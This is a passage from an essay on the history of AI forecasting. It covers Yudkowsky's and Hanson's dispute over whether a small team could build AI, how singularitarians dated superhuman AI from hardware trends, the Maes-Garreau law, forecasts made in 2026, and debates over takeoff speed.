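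In another post, Hanson listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others. A team can get further ahead when quality depends on a few crucial choices, and less far when information leaks and rivals can copy it. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added how quickly a competitor can use its output in its next round of work, which he considered one of the most important factors. They therefore disagreed partly about whether a few choices would matter more than everything else in building AI, which neither could yet check.

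### What it took in the end

The Singularity Institute never assembled its programming team. By May 2004 it had an executive director and an advocacy director, according to the institute's *The SIAI Voice* (2004). When GiveWell (2011) interviewed the institute, its four full-time employees earned a total of about $226,000 a year, and its visiting fellows programme cost about another $180,000. Together these came to roughly $400,000 a year, in the range that Yudkowsky had expected to pay for two developers. The institute described part of its work as "laying the groundwork for building an FAI team in the future", where FAI stands for Friendly AI.

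The methods that worked came from elsewhere, and small groups did find some of the crucial ideas. Four systems show how the work changed: AlexNet, which recognised objects in photographs; the transformer, the design behind modern language models; and GPT-3 and Llama 3.1, language models from OpenAI and Meta. A token is a word or part of a word.

| System | Named authors | Training data | Hardware |
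|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | 3 | 1.2 million labelled images | 2 graphics cards |
| Transformer, 2017 | 8 | 4.5 million sentence pairs, for English to German | 8 graphics chips |
| GPT-3, 2020 | 31 | 300 billion tokens | part of a large Microsoft cluster |
| Llama 3.1, 2024 | over 500 | about 15 trillion tokens | about 16,000 graphics chips |

Three people built AlexNet with two graphics cards, which is close to the basement story. But they trained it on images from ImageNet, which tens of thousands of online workers had helped to label, so it also relied on the kind of community of contributors Hanson described. The transformer depended on a few important choices, as Yudkowsky expected, but its inventors gained no lasting lead because they published it and others widely copied it.

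The code can be short. The programmer Andrej Karpathy published a version of GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, in which the model and its training loop take about 300 lines each. They rely on large software libraries, but the genome argument was still partly right, because a short program can specify a powerful learner. A small team lacks the data and computing power to train that learner into a model with broad knowledge.

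The cost of building AI also rose. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train. The highest funding tier in Yudkowsky's plan ran from $100 million to $1 billion. At typical 2025 prices, a one-gigawatt data centre costs roughly $50 billion to build and equip, fifty times the top of that tier. By 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each employed thousands of people.

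As Garfinkel argues in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Hanson was closer to the truth about content and computing power, though he clearly wasn't imagining deep learning either. Hanson was fond of Cyc's hand-entered knowledge and expected many groups to trade what they knew. Instead, single companies trained general models on text that millions of people had written for other purposes. In his original plan, Yudkowsky correctly expected that building AI would take an industry, a view he later gave up. But he also dismissed the idea of combining simple principles with a great deal of hardware and knowledge, which is a fair description of how the industry succeeded.

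### Whether a shorter path exists

The best defence of the old view is that companies found one way to build capable AI, and it may be wasteful. Children provide some evidence for this. By the age of thirteen, a child has heard perhaps 100 million words, whereas Llama 3.1 trained on the equivalent of about 11 trillion, roughly 100,000 times as many. The comparison isn't exact, because children also see and touch things, and they start with a brain that evolution has shaped. Still, children need far fewer words than today's models, and somebody might discover how to build a machine that does too.

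Better methods also make training cheaper every year. Suppose a team buys eight AI chips for a few hundred thousand dollars, each with a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second. Running them at 40% of that speed for 100 days would give the team about 2.8 × 10²² operations. Training GPT-4 took about 700 times as many. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, they would make up that difference in about six years, and the team could train a model as good as GPT-4 by around 2029.

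This doesn't give the team a lead, because it would be matching a model from 2023 while large companies used the same methods on thousands of times as many chips. Some of the efficiency gains may also appear only in large models. The basement scenario requires the team to have a discovery that the companies don't have and that keeps working without much more hardware.

AI companies have had a strong incentive to look for a way to train AI with much less computing power, because halving the cost of training would save them a fortune. They haven't found a method good enough to do without huge data centres, which is some evidence that there isn't one. That evidence is weaker than it seems if they mostly search near the methods they already use. Companies that have data centres also have less need for a method that makes them unnecessary.

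A fair test would give a small team a budget of, say, $1 million and let it use anything in the published literature. The team would have to train its system from scratch, without using the outputs of larger models, since those depend on the people and machines it claims not to need. If the system matched the best commercial models on new problems, the singularitarians' view would look much more plausible. If it went on to improve its own design on the same hardware, it would be close to what they had in mind. Repeated failures couldn't prove that a small team is unable to build such a system, but each year that serious attempts fail and larger systems stay ahead makes it less likely that a small team will do it first.

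## How the dates were arrived at

The singularitarians mostly used one of two methods to date the arrival of superhuman AI. Some estimated when computers would match the brain's processing power, and either took that year as the answer or added a few years to it. Others guessed how long the software would take to write. Both methods were incomplete, because many of the same people thought AI lacked a good theory of how minds work, and nobody could predict when one would be found.

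### Forecasts, targets and widened ranges

A forecast gives the date when someone expects an event, and a target gives the date by which they hope to bring it about. Yudkowsky gave both, and readers confused them. He called his 2000 plan an "interventionist timeline" and wrote that he was describing how to change the future, not projecting its course. In another statement from those years, he said he did not "project" when the Singularity would occur but had a "target date". He wanted it to happen in 2005 and thought he would have a reasonable chance if someone gave him a hundred million dollars a year. He added that the Singularity Institute would like to finish in 2008 or so.

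The 2005 date depended on funding he never received, so it doesn't count as a failed forecast, but it shows how small he thought the job was.

Goertzel used a similar condition in the title of a 2006 talk, *Ten Years to a Positive Singularity (If We Really, Really Try)*.

The institute also published a real forecast in about 2001. Its best guess was that its AI would pass human intelligence between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". It said this was only a guess and that the date depended heavily on funding.

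Yudkowsky gave the same range in January 2002, after a misunderstanding on the Extropians list. Rafal Smigrodzki had mentioned a Singularity "as predicted in 2006", and Yudkowsky replied that he knew of only one person who predicted that, Dan Clemmensen. Smigrodzki (2002), in *When Singularity?*, answered that he had thought the prediction was Yudkowsky's, but had since searched the archives and found that a year earlier Yudkowsky had said 2008 to 2025. Yudkowsky didn't remember saying so but took his word for it. He wrote that his current range was 2005 to 2020, "with the more likely range being 2008-2015". He gave no reason why the range now started three years earlier and ended five years earlier.

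He later explained that his real guess was 2008 to 2015, and that he had moved the dates outward until it didn't seem very likely that the Singularity would fall outside them. He never gave a probability for the wider range, so the miss alone can't show how overconfident he was. At 90% confidence, he should have expected to miss one time in ten, and at 60%, four times in ten.

Starting from a best guess and adjusting outward is risky because, as Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman argued in 1974, people usually stop too soon and end up with ranges that are too narrow. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Yudkowsky recalled that he had not yet come across this research when he made his early forecasts. In 1999 he had simply written that the most realistic estimate for a seed AI was 2020.

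### From processor speed to a year

The hardware method needs three numbers: how fast computers are now, how quickly they get faster, and how much computing a brain does. Here is an illustration with round figures. Suppose the fastest computer of 2000 does 10¹³ operations a second and speed doubles every 18 months. A brain that does B operations a second then has its match in the year

2000 + 1.5 × log₂(B / 10¹³)

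If the brain performs 10¹⁴ operations per second, it is ten times as fast as the computer of 2000. Closing that gap takes 3.3 doublings, or five years, which gives a date of 2005. If the brain performs 10¹⁷, the gap is a factor of 10,000, which takes 13.3 doublings and gives 2020.

These are also the two ends of the institute's range, 2005 to 2020. The match is probably a coincidence, since Yudkowsky said he got his range by widening a guess, but it helps explain why the range sounded reasonable to people who followed computer hardware.

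The answer changes a good deal with the inputs. The third row uses the Blue Brain project's figure for a detailed simulation of every neuron.

| Operations a second in a brain | Doubling every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 2003 | 2005 | 2007 |
| 10¹⁷ | 2013 | 2020 | 2027 |
| 2 × 10¹⁹ | 2021 | 2031 | 2042 |

The date also depends on whether the computer that matches the brain can be a supercomputer or must be a personal computer. If AI has to wait until the power of a $20 million supercomputer costs $2,000, the price must fall by a factor of 10,000, which takes another 20 years. For a brain estimated at 10¹⁴ operations per second, that moves the date from 2005 to 2025. Moravec expected computers suitable for humanlike robots in the 2020s.

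Yudkowsky used the method in *Staring into the Singularity*. In the passage Papworth quoted, he told readers to take current computing speeds, the doubling time and an estimate of the brain's power, and said that "the numbers match in: 2021". He added that he would like to do it sooner. So 2021 was the year when the hardware would be ready, not his target or his forecast for a seed AI. By the essay's reasoning, the Singularity would come in 2025, because its series of ever shorter doublings starts at human equivalence and takes four years to finish.

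Bostrom's 1998 paper treated hardware and software separately. He calculated that, if Moore's law held, computers would reach his lower estimate of the brain's processing power between 2004 and 2008 and his upper estimate between 2015 and 2024. He then argued that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the 21st century, a period ending at least nine years after the hardware reached his upper estimate.

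In his 1993 essay, *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, Vinge based his forecast largely on the steady improvement of hardware, without calculating a date. He expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising the same thing for thirty years, so Vinge gave a fixed range, 2005 to 2030, to let people check whether he was wrong.

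### When a computer costs less than an engineer

Dani Eder proposed an economic version of the hardware method on SL4 in January 2003. In the exchange *RE: Dating TEOTWAWKI* ("the end of the world as we know it"), he tried to work out when computers would be cheaper than brains for general design work.

He reasoned that a computer doing the work of one design engineer around the clock would be worth about $3 million. He put the human brain at between 100 and 100,000 teraflops, where a teraflop is 10¹² arithmetic operations a second. Dividing the value by the power needed gives the price at which the machine pays for itself:

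- $3 million / 100 teraflops = $30,000 per teraflop
- $3 million / 100,000 teraflops = $30 per teraflop

Eder thought prices were 5 to 20 years from these thresholds. He added seven years for people to put the computers to good use, and arrived at 2015 to 2030. The figures are consistent, because a thousandfold fall in price takes about ten halvings, or 15 years, which is the gap between his early and late dates.

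Michael LaTorra replied that the approach was reasonable but the inputs were too uncertain to help much in setting a date. He particularly doubted the seven years, because the next generation of machines might prove useful much sooner than personal computers had. He suggested a better indicator, a *Scientific American* article on genetic programming, in which programs evolve by variation and selection. The research used a supercomputer made of 1,000 Pentium chips, and the method had reinvented 15 patented electronic circuits or other inventions in the field.

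LaTorra was right to look at what programs could do. Eder's calculation assumes that a computer as powerful as an engineer's brain can do an engineer's job, but the main doubt was whether anyone could write the software for that. Still, 15 rediscovered inventions aren't enough to calculate a date either, without knowing how many more steps lie between designing circuits and designing minds.

### The dates compared

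Clemmensen's date of 2006 was the earliest that anyone on the lists seems to have defended as a forecast. He gave no year in his 1996 essay, but he did give reasons for expecting the event soon. He thought the hardware of the day was probably good enough for his partnership of people and computers. The partnership still needed better software for displaying information and supporting decisions, which he thought programmers could improve step by step and sell along the way.

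Kurzweil's dates, the best known, come from exponential trends. In 1999 he expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain by 2019, ten years before his date for human-level AI. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) recounts that he has repeatedly said that by 2029 an AI will be able to do everything any human can do. He puts the Singularity in 2045, when he expects people to have multiplied their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines.

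| Who and when | Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993 | 2005–2030 | greater-than-human intelligence | hardware trend and judgement |
| Bostrom, 1998 | by about 2033 | superhuman AI | hardware, with time for software |
| Moravec, 1998 | 2020s | affordable computers fit for humanlike robots | hardware |
| Yudkowsky, 1999 | 2020 | a seed AI passes human level | judgement |
| Yudkowsky, 2000 | 2005–2010 | a finished seed AI | target |
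| Yudkowsky, *Staring into the Singularity* | 2021 | computers match the brain | hardware |
| Singularity Institute, about 2001 | 2005–2020, probably 2008 or 2010 | its AI passes human level | judgement, dependent on funding |
| Yudkowsky, January 2002 | 2005–2020, more likely 2008–2015 | the Singularity | a narrower guess, widened |
| Clemmensen, by January 2002 | 2006 | the Singularity | existing hardware, gradual software work |
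| Eder, 2003 | 2015–2030 | the Singularity | cost of computers against engineers |
| Kurzweil, from 1999 and 2005 | 2029 and 2045 | human-level AI, then the Singularity | exponential trends |

People who based their dates mainly on hardware generally gave later ones than people who planned to write the software, which is odd if hardware was a requirement. By Yudkowsky's figure of 10¹⁷ operations a second, computers would not match a brain until about 2020, yet he thought the singularity was more likely to come between 2008 and 2015. He could hold both views only by assuming that a seed AI needs much less computing power than a brain, or that it could borrow the rest from the Internet.

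In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky had allowed for anything from a tenth of a brain's computing power to a hundred times as much. In the illustration above, a tenth of 10¹⁷ gives 2015 and a hundred times 10¹⁷ gives 2030. His uncertainty about one design could therefore move the date by 15 years, even if everyone agreed about the brain's computing power and Moore's law.

### Doubts on the lists

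Some list members made fun of predicting dates. Hales (2002), in *I've decided when the Singularity will occur*, announced "in a fit of collossal humility" that it would arrive on 21 December 2012, when the Mayan calendar ended. That was a Friday, so he set it for 4pm, Mayan standard time, to let everyone leave work early for the party.

In June 2002, in the thread *Re: New Scientist Note: Singularity by 2010?*, an Extropians subscriber checked the predictions in a 1997 timeline by a futurist named Pearson. The first ten in biotechnology and medicine were due by 2001. The subscriber didn't think any of them had come true on a wide scale. Artificial blood and an artificial pancreas had reached clinical trials, but nobody was using thought recognition or home blood-test kits linked to a doctor. He concluded that people would rather have futurists entertain them than inform them.

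Yudkowsky objected to dates read off a curve. In 2001 he wrote that world population had followed a hyperbola more closely than an exponential, and that the hyperbola went to infinity in 2029. People confused this with Vinge's singularity because it was a mathematical singularity on a futuristic graph, but it had nothing to do with greater-than-human intelligence. It wasn't a good forecast of population either, because the growth rate had been falling since the late 1960s.

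His objection also applies in part to the hardware method. Processor speed is better evidence than population, because an AI has to run on processors. But reaching 10¹⁷ operations a second doesn't make a program intelligent, just as population growth doesn't improve anyone's brain. Yudkowsky later made a similar argument in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, where an imaginary Moravec in 1988 uses a graph of computing power to predict AI in about 2010. An AI may use computing power quite differently from a brain, so its designers can't infer how much they will need from the brain's figure.

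### Kelly's Maes-Garreau Point

Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, suspected that wishful thinking had set the dates. Several of her colleagues hoped to live forever by copying their minds into computers. In a 1993 talk, "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea", she compared the dates given by everyone she could find who had publicly predicted such copying with the years they would turn 70. According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, the years matched for all of them.

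Maes neither wrote up the talk nor kept the data, so Kevin Kelly (2007), in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, tried to repeat the exercise. With a researcher's help, he gathered all the predictions of the Singularity he could find and charted them against the forecasters' birth dates. In half the cases, the forecaster would live to see the Singularity, assuming a lifespan of 100 years. The journalist Joel Garreau had noticed the same hope of living to see other technologies, and Kelly named his rule after Maes and Garreau. Under this rule, most favourable predictions about future technology fall before the Maes-Garreau Point, the latest date at which a prediction can come true while the person who made it is still alive.

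Kelly's result is much weaker than Maes's. Maes claimed that the dates bunched up just before death, while Kelly found only that half of them came before it. If a 40-year-old who lives to 100 picked a year at random from the next hundred, it would fall within his lifetime 60% of the time, so half is no more than chance would produce. Kelly admitted that he hadn't checked many other predictions, and offered the more innocent explanation that people find it hard to imagine the world after their own death.

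Commenters on LessWrong also found the chart unreliable. It gave no references, misspelled Robin Hanson's name and gave him a date that didn't reflect his writing. It listed Yudkowsky under 2005, which one commenter thought was the early end of the 2005 to 2020 range, though Kelly might instead have mistaken the target date for a forecast. The chart listed Bostrom under 2004, the earliest year he thought hardware might reach his lowest estimate of the brain's computing power. If the date came from that estimate, Kelly turned a statement about computers into a prediction of the Singularity.

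Yudkowsky's prediction would not have fit the law even with the corrected date. He was born in 1979, so he would have been about 26 in 2005 and 41 in 2020. If he was thinking wishfully, he wasn't choosing a date just in time to avoid death.

### Always about twenty years away

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested the idea on better data. Researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of them with a date for its arrival. Stuart Armstrong reduced each dated prediction to a single year for human-level AI. When a forecaster gave a range, he used the midpoint, and when a forecaster gave a year with even odds, he used that year.

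For 55 of the predictions, he and Kaj Sotala could also estimate how long the forecaster would live. Only 12 of these (22%) put AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so the strict version of the law failed. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports almost no correlation (−0.017) between age and predicted waiting time in the same dataset. If people were placing AI just before their own deaths, older forecasters would have expected it much sooner than younger ones.

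Armstrong and Sotala did find a different pattern. Of 62 expert predictions, 21 put AI between 16 and 25 years away, as did 13 of 33 by non-experts. The fifteen predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. One explanation is that predicting AI in about twenty years makes a forecaster's work seem important, but nobody can prove him wrong during his career. Armstrong and Sotala considered the clustering only weak evidence of this. They were more troubled that experts disagreed by fifty years and did no better than journalists and amateurs.

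The midpoint of Vinge's range is 2017, 24 years after he gave it, and the midpoint of Eder's is 2022, 19 years after. Both intervals are typical of the field. The range Yudkowsky gave in 2002 has a midpoint of 2012, only ten years later, so his earlier date was not simply a habit of the field.

A forecast that stays twenty years away can be reasonable. Suppose AI depends on a discovery that has a 3.4% chance of happening in any given year. It then has an even chance of happening within twenty years, and if it hasn't happened after ten, it still has an even chance of happening in the next twenty. But someone who reasons this way should give a very wide range of dates. In 2002, a 90% range would have run from about 2003 to 2088, with less than a 40% chance of the discovery happening between 2005 and 2020.

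Armstrong and Sotala drew a related distinction between grind and insight. Grind is work that progresses steadily with effort and money, such as making faster chips, and people predict it fairly well. Insight is a new idea, and mathematicians rarely try to predict when one will come. Anyone who forecasts that AI will arrive when computers match the brain's computing power is treating the whole problem as grind, and Armstrong and Sotala complained that many forecasters never argued for this assumption. Yudkowsky could not consistently have argued for it, because he thought AI research lacked theory more than labour. His own dates rested on the assumption that he already had most of the insight and needed only a few years of grind.

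### What had happened by 2010 and 2020

The hardware arrived roughly on schedule. IBM's Blue Gene/L passed 10¹⁴ operations a second in 2005, and Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, passed 10¹⁷ in 2018. The illustration above gives 2005 and 2020 for these speeds, and Bostrom's two windows were also right. The price fell too. In 2025, a graphics card that sold for about $2,000 did around 10¹⁴ operations a second, close to what Moravec had said a humanlike robot would need.

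The people who had calculated when the hardware would be ready were mostly right, but they couldn't predict from that when AI would arrive. By the end of 2010, Clemmensen's date and the two years the institute had thought most likely had passed, and the institute had no seed AI and no team to build one. By the end of 2020, Yudkowsky's whole range had passed too. Programs had beaten the best human players at Go, predicted the shapes of proteins and learned to write fluent paragraphs, but none could do a programmer's job unaided, let alone redesign itself.

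In *The Technological Singularity*, a talk at a conference on applied AI in July 2010, Vinge (2010) said he was keeping his range of dates. He still thought the Singularity was the most likely outcome for the relatively near future, barring a catastrophe. One reason was that supercomputers had reached 10¹⁵ operations a second and seemed to be following Moravec's projection. He also noted that computer models and Bayesian methods had taken over much of science, and predicted that the next few years of work on self-driving cars and machine translation would be "profoundly interesting". This prediction proved sound, since deep learning transformed both fields within the decade.

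His other argument was that the singularity could come about in several ways. Besides AI, he listed the amplification of human intelligence, networks of people and computers, and what he called Digital Gaia, a world full of tiny connected sensors and processors. Hundreds of thousands of researchers were working on one or another, many without knowing they were contributing to a singularity. If each of the four had a 30% chance of succeeding by 2030, and those chances were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. The true figure would be lower, because all four need cheap computing and a better understanding of intelligence, and a shortage of either would hold them all back.

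Vinge's range remains open until the end of 2030. Eder's and Bostrom's ranges also remain open, and Kurzweil's two dates are still to come. The forecasters who turned out to be wrong had expected a small group to write the program within about ten years.

### Forecasts in 2026

Some current forecasts put the date as near as the old ones did, while others put it decades away. In July 2026, Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, listed August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI, which has to pass a fixed set of tests. It listed October 2032 for a more demanding version that also has to assemble a model car. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reported a median year of 2050 among its experts and 2047 among its superforecasters, people with an outstanding record on other questions.

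Much of the difference comes from the definitions. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about an AI better than nine out of ten professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. The dates of 2050 and 2047 also apply only if such an AI arrives before 2100, which the panel thought 80% likely, so the panel gave roughly half that, a 40% chance, to seeing it by 2050. These dates are 24 and 21 years away, within the range where Armstrong and Sotala found many earlier forecasts. The institute has said that recent results on AI tests suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

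The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, uses a measure of what AI systems can do in place of processor speed. The measure is METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for the tasks that an AI completes half the time. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimate that this horizon doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which it evaluated in March 2026. If the trend holds from that starting point, the dates are as follows.

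| Length of task for a person | Doublings from 16 hours | Date |
|---|---|---|
| one working month (167 hours) | 3.4 | mid-2027 |
| one working year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | late 2028 |
| ten working years (20,000 hours) | 10.3 | late 2029 |

Like the hardware method, this one extends a steady trend to a chosen threshold to get a date. It is a better starting point, because finishing a programmer's task is much closer to intelligence than running at a certain speed. The choice of threshold also affects the date less, since a hundredfold increase takes about two and a half years instead of ten. But METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and its tasks have clear goals and checkable answers. Research on new AI designs often has neither, so an AI that could finish a year's programming might still be unable to choose which project to start.

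## Takeoff speed, arrival date and accelerating returns

In June 2002, Kurzweil expected machines to match human intelligence by 2029 but put the Singularity in the mid-2040s. He therefore allowed about sixteen years for a transition that Yudkowsky expected to take hours or weeks. Yudkowsky also expected the transition to begin earlier, between 2005 and 2020 by his estimate that year. If human-level AI does arrive in 2029, as Kurzweil predicted, superintelligence could still follow within a week, as Yudkowsky thought.

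### Kurzweil's accelerating returns

Kurzweil argues that technology as a whole advances exponentially because each generation of tools helps people build the next. His 2001 précis of *The Singularity Is Near*, which a subscriber reposted on the Extropians list, supports this with a graph of how much computing speed $1,000 would buy, based on 49 famous calculators and computers. By his reckoning, that amount doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

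The strongest part of this evidence is that the trend continued from one technology to the next. Moore's law covers only integrated circuits, which Kurzweil counted as the fifth technology on the curve, after mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. Each took over when the one before it could improve no further. He expected circuits to stop shrinking by 2019 and another technology to replace them. In *Singularity Chat with Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil* (2002), an online interview with audience questions, he said his trends had also continued smoothly through wars and depressions. If so, a forecaster doesn't need to know who will make the next advance, and a setback for any one company hardly matters.

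He gave a simple model of the process in *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (2002). Let V be the computing power that a dollar buys and W the stock of knowledge about building computers. Computing power is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power:

V = C₁W and dW/dt = C₂V, so dW/dt = C₁C₂W

The solution is an exponential with a fixed doubling time. Kurzweil thought the doubling time was shrinking, because a successful technology also attracts more money.

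He then extended the idea from computing to progress in general, which he said was doubling in speed every ten years. He wrote that the 21st century would bring about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the 2001 pace, and that the next 25 years would bring 100. Counting every year in a decade at the speed reached by the decade's end reproduces his totals. The next 25 years then contain 10 × 2 + 10 × 4 + 5 × 8 = 100 years of progress, and the century contains 20,460. If the speed rises smoothly within each decade, the totals fall to 67 and about 14,800.

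This part of the case is much weaker than the graph of computers. Anyone can check how fast a machine runs and what it cost, but there is no agreed unit of progress. Kurzweil relied on the shrinking gaps between events such as the first cells, the wheel and the World Wide Web, but he chose the events, and recent ones are easier to think of. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson complained in *The Singularity Is Far* that Kurzweil saw exponentials everywhere, from the cost of DNA sequencing to the number of mobile phones. Aaronson granted, however, that Kurzweil knew every curve of this kind must eventually flatten.

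Kurzweil expected that nobody would be left behind unless they chose to be. In *A singularity q + a*, Kurzweil (2005) predicted tiny robots throughout people's bodies and brains, and an "intimate merger" of people and machines. In his précis, he argued that there would be no real break, because growth rates would stay finite and enhanced people would be able to follow what was happening. He didn't expect any single project to get far ahead of the others either. When a programmer in the 2002 chat asked which project to join, he answered that the Singularity would come out of thousands of smaller advances in many fields.

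### Leaving the curve

Yudkowsky, who was in the audience for that chat, asked how Kurzweil could expect superintelligent AI in 2029 but no tear in "the fabric of human understanding" until 2040. Kurzweil, who had actually said the mid-2040s, replied that a machine able to pass for human in conversation would not transform history at once. There would have to be many more such machines, and they would have to develop into true superintelligences and combine with nanotechnology, which would "take a bit longer".

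Goertzel had praised Kurzweil on SL4 for helping people to understand the Singularity. Yudkowsky (2002) replied in *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity* that Kurzweil was describing "the ordinary progress of technology". He objected that on Kurzweil's graphs, industry produces superhuman minds that then have no effect on the trend. His example was a timeline on which $1,000 buys the computing power of one human brain and, a decade later, that of a thousand brains. That is one doubling a year, the same rate Kurzweil had measured when human beings were doing all the work.

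Yudkowsky had also asked Kurzweil, at a Foresight Institute gathering, why AIs that thought a million times as fast as people wouldn't speed up technology. Kurzweil replied that this was another reason to expect Moore's law to stay on course. Yudkowsky found the answer bizarre, but it has some merit. Chips get harder to improve, and in 2020 Nicholas Bloom and three other economists estimated that doubling their density took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Keeping up with Moore's law therefore already requires rapidly growing research effort, which AI could supply.

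It could supply far more than that, though. An 18-fold increase over four decades means that the research needed doubles about every ten years. A millionfold increase is 20 doublings, enough to cover two centuries of rising difficulty at once. Yudkowsky returned to the example in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, and *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* quotes his question of whether minds that fast would still need a year and a half to produce their next generation of hardware. If only thinking took time, they would need 47 seconds. Building the chip factory would take much longer, so the answer is between 47 seconds and 18 months, and neither man's argument determines where in that range.

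Kurzweil's model holds constant C₂, the amount of new knowledge that a given amount of computing yields, and so leaves out the step that mattered most to Yudkowsky. If the computers are themselves the researchers, C₂ rises with W and growth is faster than any exponential, as in Yudkowsky's strong self-improvement. Kurzweil accepted this elsewhere. In his précis, he imagined scientists who improve their own intelligence until they think a million times as fast, when "an hour would result in a century of progress". A million hours is about 114 years, so the speed alone accounts for the century. He never explained why those scientists would leave his timeline for the 2030s unchanged.

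The dispute was also about whether anyone could affect the date. According to Yudkowsky, Kurzweil thought any suggestion that individuals might hasten or improve the Singularity weakened the case that it was inevitable. For the singularitarians, a project like theirs would have been nearly pointless if the whole economy determined the date.

### The three schools

Yudkowsky (2007) sorted these views in "Three Major Singularity Schools". For each school he separated a core claim from a strong one.

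| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to the future | Progress follows smooth curves, so people can predict when AI will arrive | Kurzweil, John Smart and perhaps Alvin Toffler |
| Event Horizon | Minds better than ours will make the future far stranger than most science fiction | Nobody can predict anything about that future without being as intelligent as those minds | Vinge |
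| Intelligence Explosion | Better minds can build still better minds | Each improvement leads on average to more than one further improvement of similar size, up to superintelligence | Good and Yudkowsky |

Yudkowsky argued that the three schools' core claims support one another but their strong claims conflict. Someone who extends Moore's law past the arrival of superhuman AI to describe the year 2099 contradicts both of the other schools, because the AI's actions should be unpredictable and its progress should be much faster than the curve. He was annoyed by the "Singularity paste" people made by mashing the three schools together.

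The schools also differ in what they predict. Accelerating Change derives both a date and a speed from the same graph. The Intelligence Explosion gives a reason to expect rapid progress once AI is good enough, but no date or exact speed. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that no mathematics could predict the trajectory of a hard takeoff. A commenter on *Hard Takeoff* objected that Yudkowsky therefore couldn't rule out slower speeds. The objection is fair, because self-sustaining growth can still be slow.

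Yudkowsky himself had helped combine forecasts of the arrival date with arguments about takeoff speed. *Staring into the Singularity* used a hardware curve to set a date of 2021 and, in the same short passage, based its takeoff on AIs that shorten the doubling time.

### Where the forecasters stood

In the table below, "soon" means within twenty years of the forecast and "fast" means a takeoff of hours to weeks. All the dates except More's and Muehlhauser's come from the forecasts already described.

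| Forecaster | Expected takeoff | Expected date | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemmensen, by 2002 | hours for software, up to three weeks for new hardware | 2006 | fast and soon |
| Yudkowsky, 2002 | hours to weeks | 2005–2020 | fast and soon |
| Vinge, 1993 and 2005 | hard takeoff plausible, perhaps likely | 2005–2030 | probably fast, soon or later |
| Goertzel, 2006 | between hard and soft | 2016, given enough effort | in between, soon |
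| Muehlhauser and Salamon, 2012 | fairly rapid | substantial chance before 2100 | probably fast, no near date |
| Kurzweil, 2002 | about sixteen years | starts by 2029 | gradual and later |
| More, 2002 | a "surge", in stages | around mid-century | gradual and later |
| Hanson, 1998 | the whole economy speeds up, perhaps doubling monthly | within about 50 years | gradual and later |

Vinge is the hardest to place, because he treated takeoff speed as an open question but strongly preferred a slow one. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) defined a soft takeoff as one that takes years, so that people might not agree on when it began. A hard takeoff might take less than 100 hours and come without obvious warning, like an avalanche. He could be hopeful about a soft takeoff but found it "very difficult to muster optimism" about a hard one, which he imagined starting from an innocent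 experiment, a marketing coup or an arms race. He favoured work on amplifying human intelligence because, even if it didn't slow events down, it might help people keep up with them. In a later talk, summarised by Brand in *Non-Singularity scenarios*, he still expected AIs to pass people "with shocking suddenness" within the next few decades.

Goertzel's early date assumed a determined effort, not a continuation of current trends. In *The Hard Takeoff Hypothesis* (2011), he wrote that curves of technological progress suggested a date between 2040 and 2060. He later used "semihard" for a takeoff between hard and soft.

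Hanson is in the gradual group because he expected no single project to get far ahead, although the growth he described, with the economy doubling every month, would still be fast. More gave a range of 2020 to 2100 and thought people would become posthuman in stages, probably achieving very long lives before superintelligence. He also worried that the idea of a sudden Singularity on a fixed date would appeal to people as a "Future Rapture", and that they would wait for it instead of acting.

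Moravec isn't in the table because his contemporaries disagreed about where he belonged. Yudkowsky cited him in 1998 as a fellow believer in a "Strong Singularity". Max More used Moravec's name for the runaway kind, in which superintelligence follows immediately from human-level AI. But Vinge listed Moravec's book *Robot* under soft takeoffs, next to Kurzweil's.

### How speed and date ran together

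One cause of the confusion was the word "Singularity". In his letter to *Dr. Dobb's Journal*, Yudkowsky recalled that after Vinge introduced the term, others tried to calculate when the Singularity would happen. The best-known attempt matched Moore's law to an estimate of the brain's processing power and gave 2035. Some people, including Yudkowsky, also speculated half-seriously that progress afterwards would go to infinity. Readers could easily mistake these ideas for a single forecast based on one graph. Yudkowsky eventually wrote on his website that the Singularity he worked on had "little to do with Moore's Law" and told readers to forget the word.

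Titles such as *The Singularity Is Near* and "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity" added to the confusion between arrival date and takeoff speed. They refer to the date, but the singularity is famous for being sudden, so people can easily hear "near" and "sudden" as a single claim and accept or reject both together.

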